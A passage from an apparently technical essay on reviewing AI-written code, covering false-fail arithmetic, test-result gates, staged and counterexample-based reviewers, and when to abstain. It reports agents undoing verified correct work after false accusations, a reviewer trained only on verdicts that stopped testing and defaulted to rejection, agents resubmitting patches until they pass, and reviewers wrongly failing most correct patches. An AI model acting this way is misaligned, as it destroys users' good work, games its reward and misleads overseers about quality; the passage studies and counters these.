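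Mao and colleagues also tried three safeguards on two of the models. Without them, the agents damaged work in 42% of runs. The rate fell to 13% when the agents were instructed to present new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. It fell to 12% when the software blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed again. When the block applied only after signs that the agent was giving in, the rate was 11%.

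These results probably overstate how well the safeguards work. Every accusation was false and nothing in the workspace supported it, so a rule that demanded evidence was unlikely to err. The experiment doesn't measure how often the same rule would block a justified correction. A coding agent that is told "the tests failed" is also in a better position than these agents, because it can rerun the tests.

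### The arithmetic of repeated review

Some pipelines accept a patch only if it passes every one of several reviews. If each review independently rejects correct code with probability f, a correct patch passes all k reviews with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. For five reviews and f = 10%, this is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so 41% of correct patches get at least one rejection.

| False-fail rate per review | Passes 1 review | Passes 3 | Passes 5 | Passes 10 |
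|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

Accepting a patch as soon as any review passes it has the opposite problem. If each review misses a defect 10% of the time, a defective patch has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five. A coding agent that resubmits the same patch until it passes raises its chances in the same way. If the reviews were independent, a majority vote of five would cut both error rates from 10% to about 1%.

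Errors often aren't independent across reviews, because reviews that use the same model, prompt and evidence tend to repeat the same mistakes, as in Llama's five votes against the PHP patch. Suppose a reviewer always fails a particular 8% of correct patches and fails the others about 2% of the time. Its average false-fail rate is still 10%, but 82% of correct patches now pass all five reviews, compared with 59% if the errors were independent. The 8% that always fail will never pass, even with retries or a majority vote.

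The patch may also change between reviews, because after a false fail the coding agent edits correct code and may introduce a real fault.

### Letting the test result decide

When a test result settles the verdict, a mechanical gate avoids the conflict by having ordinary code, not a model, read the test record and store the verdict. When Guo and colleagues gave Llama the official test results, it misread them on 10 of 61 correct patches. A gate would have passed all 61, because those tests defined what counted as correct.

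Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *UserSWE*, combine a gate with model judgment. Their benchmark has coding agents fix bugs over several turns of conversation, and official tests run after every turn. One model, the Judge, then writes a verdict on each requirement, and a Reviewer model from another company can rewrite it. Finally, ordinary code applies four rules:

1. If the official test for a requirement passed, the requirement counts as met, even if a model wrote "no".
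2. If a model gives credit despite a failed official test, it needs a rewritten test that has passed a set of checks. Otherwise the answer becomes "no".
3. If a model reports that the agent changed no files but the files have changed, it must answer again.
4. If the requirements in the verdict don't match the task's own list, the software refuses the verdict.

The second rule lets agents appeal against tests that are too strict. In one case, a test called a battery function by the name used in the reference patch, but the agent had written an equivalent function under another name. The rewritten test kept every expected value but found the function by its inputs instead of its name. A rewritten test must pass on the agent's code without breaking other tests, and it must fail on the original code. The Reviewer must also agree that it still checks the requested behaviour. About half of the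 127 requests succeeded.

Reviewers rewrote 41% of the Judges' decisions, most often because test results or executed commands did not support a claim. As Reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 62% and Claude Opus 5 rewrote 25%. These figures count disagreements between models, not proven errors, and the two Reviewers checked different Judges. They still suggest that a second model's approval is a less stable standard than a test record.

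*ExecuGraph* (Deekshith, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) went further and made the reviewer's comments advisory, so only the results of running the code determine whether it is accepted. During early development, the reviewer could block code, and it suppressed correct programs when it was confidently wrong.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether this helps. Removing the reviewer left the pass rate unchanged at 76.7% on 30 programming problems. But in the published algorithm, the agent that rewrites failed code receives the error output and not the review, so removing the reviewer could hardly have changed the result. A useful experiment would have compared the advisory reviewer with one that can block code.

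### A staged review without official tests

Both of those systems could rely on tests written in advance. A pipeline reviewing a new bug fix usually can't, and Guo and colleagues built a staged review for that situation. It tries the cheaper and more objective checks first and stops as soon as one gives an answer:

- Stage 0 fails the patch if the agent changed no code.
- Stage 1 examines the code without running it and fails the patch if the patch itself introduced an error, such as a name that nothing defines.
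- Stage 2 has Gemini 2.5 Pro write a test, in up to three attempts. If the test fails on the unpatched code, as it should, the pipeline follows its result on the patched code, pass or fail.
- Stage 3 sends everything still undecided to Llama 3.1 8B, which votes five times and may answer "uncertain".

On 121 patches by GPT-5.4, the pipeline reached a decision on 89% (its coverage), and a third of those decisions were wrong. It caught 76% of the defective patches but also failed 66% of the correct ones. The published rates fit these counts:

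| Verdict | Correct patches | Defective patches |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 4 | 15 |
| Fail | 21 | 68 |
| Uncertain | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 32 | 89 |

The pipeline's fail verdicts were right 76% of the time, but rejecting every patch would have been right 74% of the time, because that share of the patches was defective. Only 4 of its 19 pass verdicts were right. On this set, the pipeline was hardly better than chance at telling good patches from bad. It did somewhat better on 59 patches by Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it rejected 80% of the defective patches and 67% of the correct ones.

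The last stage, Llama, produced 19 of the 21 false fails. The first three stages decided only 36 of the 121 patches, about 15 of which were empty, and the other 85 went to Llama. If the counts in the table are right, about 27 of those 85 were correct, and Llama rejected 70% of them. It had rejected a similar share, 75%, when it had only unchecked notes, and none when it had official test results. A gate removes the risk of misreading a decisive result, but most of these patches had no decisive result.

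We estimate that if the pipeline had returned "uncertain" instead of asking Llama, it would have decided 36 patches and got about 9 wrong (25%). Guo and colleagues themselves advise against passing a patch based on one generated test. If the pipeline had also followed that advice, it would have decided about 26 patches and got 2 wrong (8%). But all of those verdicts would be fails, so every correct patch would be either wrongly rejected or left for another reviewer.

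Better test generation would shift more decisions to the early stages, but progress was slow. On the 32 development patches, extra support for running and repairing the tests increased the number that gave a decision from 13 to 16.

### Requiring evidence that others can run

When no decisive check exists, the pipeline can make the reviewer produce one. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a reviewer called Arbiter to do this for programs written for coding competitions. Arbiter can run code but can't see the official tests or a correct solution. To reject a program for any reason other than a compile error, it has to submit a small generator that prints an input on which the program should fail. An outside judge checks that the problem's rules allow this input, then runs the program on it and checks the outcome against a reference solution.

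After training, the model found a valid counterexample for 63% of faulty programs, up from 41%. Its verdict accuracy on a mix of correct and faulty programs rose from 71% to 87%.

When the model was rewarded only for correct verdicts, it largely stopped testing, because 85% of the training programs were faulty and "fail" was usually the right answer. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per review to below one, and its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The final scheme gave 0.05 points for a correct fail verdict and another 0.75 for a working counterexample. Teams that grade their reviewers only on verdicts may also encourage them to skip testing.

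As with generated tests, finding no failure doesn't prove that a program is correct. A pipeline that rejected code only when it had a counterexample would avoid almost all false fails, but it would also pass every faulty program the reviewer failed to break. For Arbiter, this was 21% of the faulty programs on harder contest problems. Ordinary bug fixes also have no reference solution to supply the expected result.

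Deng and colleagues also measured how many false fails it costs to avoid a false pass. In a comparison run, they penalised the model for passing faulty programs. On 630 harder contest programs, the published percentages fit these counts:

| Training | False passes (of 420 faulty programs) | False fails (of 210 correct programs) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 46 | 49 |
| Penalty for false passes | 31 | 78 |

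The penalty prevented 15 false passes but added 29 false fails. With this mix of programs, the penalty is worthwhile only if a false pass is about twice as harmful as a false fail. Deng and colleagues left it out of the final version because a false fail can discard a correct program.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar requirement on broader tasks, with seven coding models. A separate critic model received the task and the agent's changes, and in some versions the full record of the agent's work. It had to run its own checks, base its claims on the output it saw, and report "unverified" if it couldn't run the decisive check. If the critic objected, the agent revised the work once, and the software accepted the new version without another review.

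They compared this with several designs that have no critic. In one group, when the agent first tries to finish, the software sends a message that an automated check found the task incomplete. No check was run, so the message is a false fail whenever the work is correct.

| Design | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench Verified | Cost relative to no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic that runs its own checks | 5.9 to 9.5 points | 3.9 to 6.6 points | 1.00 to 1.25 times |
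| Automatic rejection | 2.1 to 6.0 points | 4.1 to 6.2 points | 1.48 to 1.76 times |

Even the baseless rejection improved average accuracy, which seems to conflict with the damage found by Imbue and by Mao and colleagues. The results probably differ because of how much of the work was already correct. Without review, the agents solved about 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the SWE-bench tasks, so a rejection often sent back work that needed fixing. Mao and colleagues started with only correct work, so its accuracy could only fall. A false fail therefore does more harm as coding agents improve.

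On SWE-bench Verified, the best critic was only slightly more accurate than the best automatic rejection, and its main advantage was lower cost. Its objections can also be easy to confirm. In one task, an agent wrote a search pattern for dates in log lines that contain an internet address. The critic tried a line with the date before the address and showed that the pattern missed the date. The agent fixed the pattern, which then passed the official test.

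Zhang and colleagues measured the final accuracy of the work, not the critic's false-fail rate, so larger gains elsewhere may hide cases where correct work was broken. The critic's instructions favour rejection because they treat an ambiguous requirement as unmet. In a follow-up on Terminal-Bench, accuracy was 62.7% with one critic and 65.8% with four, any of which could send the work back. Four critics should produce more false fails than one, since each adds another chance of a wrong objection, but here an objection led to just one revision, which limits the damage.

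### When a passing test should not override the reviewer

Always letting passing tests override a fail verdict makes sense only if the tests cover everything that matters. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed automated tests. Deng and colleagues also tested Arbiter on 1,046 competition programs that had passed the standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. Arbiter broke 51% of these. A pipeline that let the standard tests override Arbiter would have accepted them all.

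Suppose 1,000 patches pass their tests and 150 of them are still defective. The reviewer fails 90 of the defective patches and 85 of the correct ones. Overriding every fail verdict would avoid 85 false fails but let 90 defects through. If a false fail costs $10 and a false pass costs $200, overriding the verdicts would save $850 and cost $18,000, even though almost half of the fail verdicts were wrong.

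A narrower rule is to check the reviewer's reason against the tool result. If 20 of the 85 false fails rest on the claim that the tests failed, the pipeline can discard that claim and leave the other verdicts alone. A false reason doesn't prove that the patch is correct, so the pipeline should review the patch again unless the tests are decisive. The rules below are a proposal, based on the studies above, for applying this to each kind of conflict. They assume that the team has already ruled out faults in the surrounding software.

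| Conflict | What the pipeline does |
|---|---|
| The reviewer claims that tests failed, but they passed and they define the task | Record a pass |
| The reviewer claims that tests failed, but they passed and cover only part of the task | Discard the reason, then get a new review from a different model |
| The reviewer names a fault that the tests don't cover | Run an example that should show the fault, and fail the patch if it does |
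| A required test failed, but the reviewer passes the patch | Record a fail, unless a further run or the written requirement shows that the failure doesn't count |
| No usable test result exists | Run the tests again, or record "uncertain" |

### When to abstain

An "uncertain" verdict is useful when a mistake would cost more than asking a person. Suppose a person can settle a case for $5, with the other costs as before. Passing the patch is cheapest if the chance of a defect is below 2.5%, and failing it is cheapest if the chance is above 50%. In between, the pipeline should ask. This calculation assumes that the person is always right and that the reviewer's estimates are accurate. The second assumption is doubtful for models that fail most correct patches when their evidence is weak.

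Abstention can make a reviewer look better than it is, since one that always answers "uncertain" makes no errors. When Guo and colleagues let GPT-4.1 use tools, it made fewer errors per decision than the staged review did on the same patches, 36% against 46% in one sample and 11% against 33% in another. But it decided only 22 of 40 patches in the first sample and 9 of 20 in the second, so the 11% is a single error. It also used at least 58 times as many input tokens as the staged review. A team comparing reviewers needs both the error rate and the share of cases decided.

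The pipeline must also handle a missing verdict safely. In UserSWE, if the Reviewer is unavailable, the run stops and the unreviewed verdict does not take effect.

### Screening a reviewer before use

Some models are too unreliable to use as reviewers, and a small test can identify the worst of them. The 32 patches that Guo and colleagues used to choose each model's format included 21 correct ones. Judging by the published counts, Qwen-2.5 72B rejected about 11 of those 21 even in its better format. It then rejected 15 of the 32 correct patches in the main test. A team that had screened it on the first set could have dropped it before it made those later errors.

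A set that small can't show that a reviewer is good. A reviewer that makes no errors on 21 correct patches could still have a false-fail rate of up to 13%. The screening set should also include the material that misled models in earlier studies, such as blocked test commands, old failure descriptions and an unsupported opinion from another reviewer. The test has to use the real pipeline's exact prompt and format, and the team should repeat it whenever either changes, because Qwen-2.5 32B's error rate depended heavily on them.
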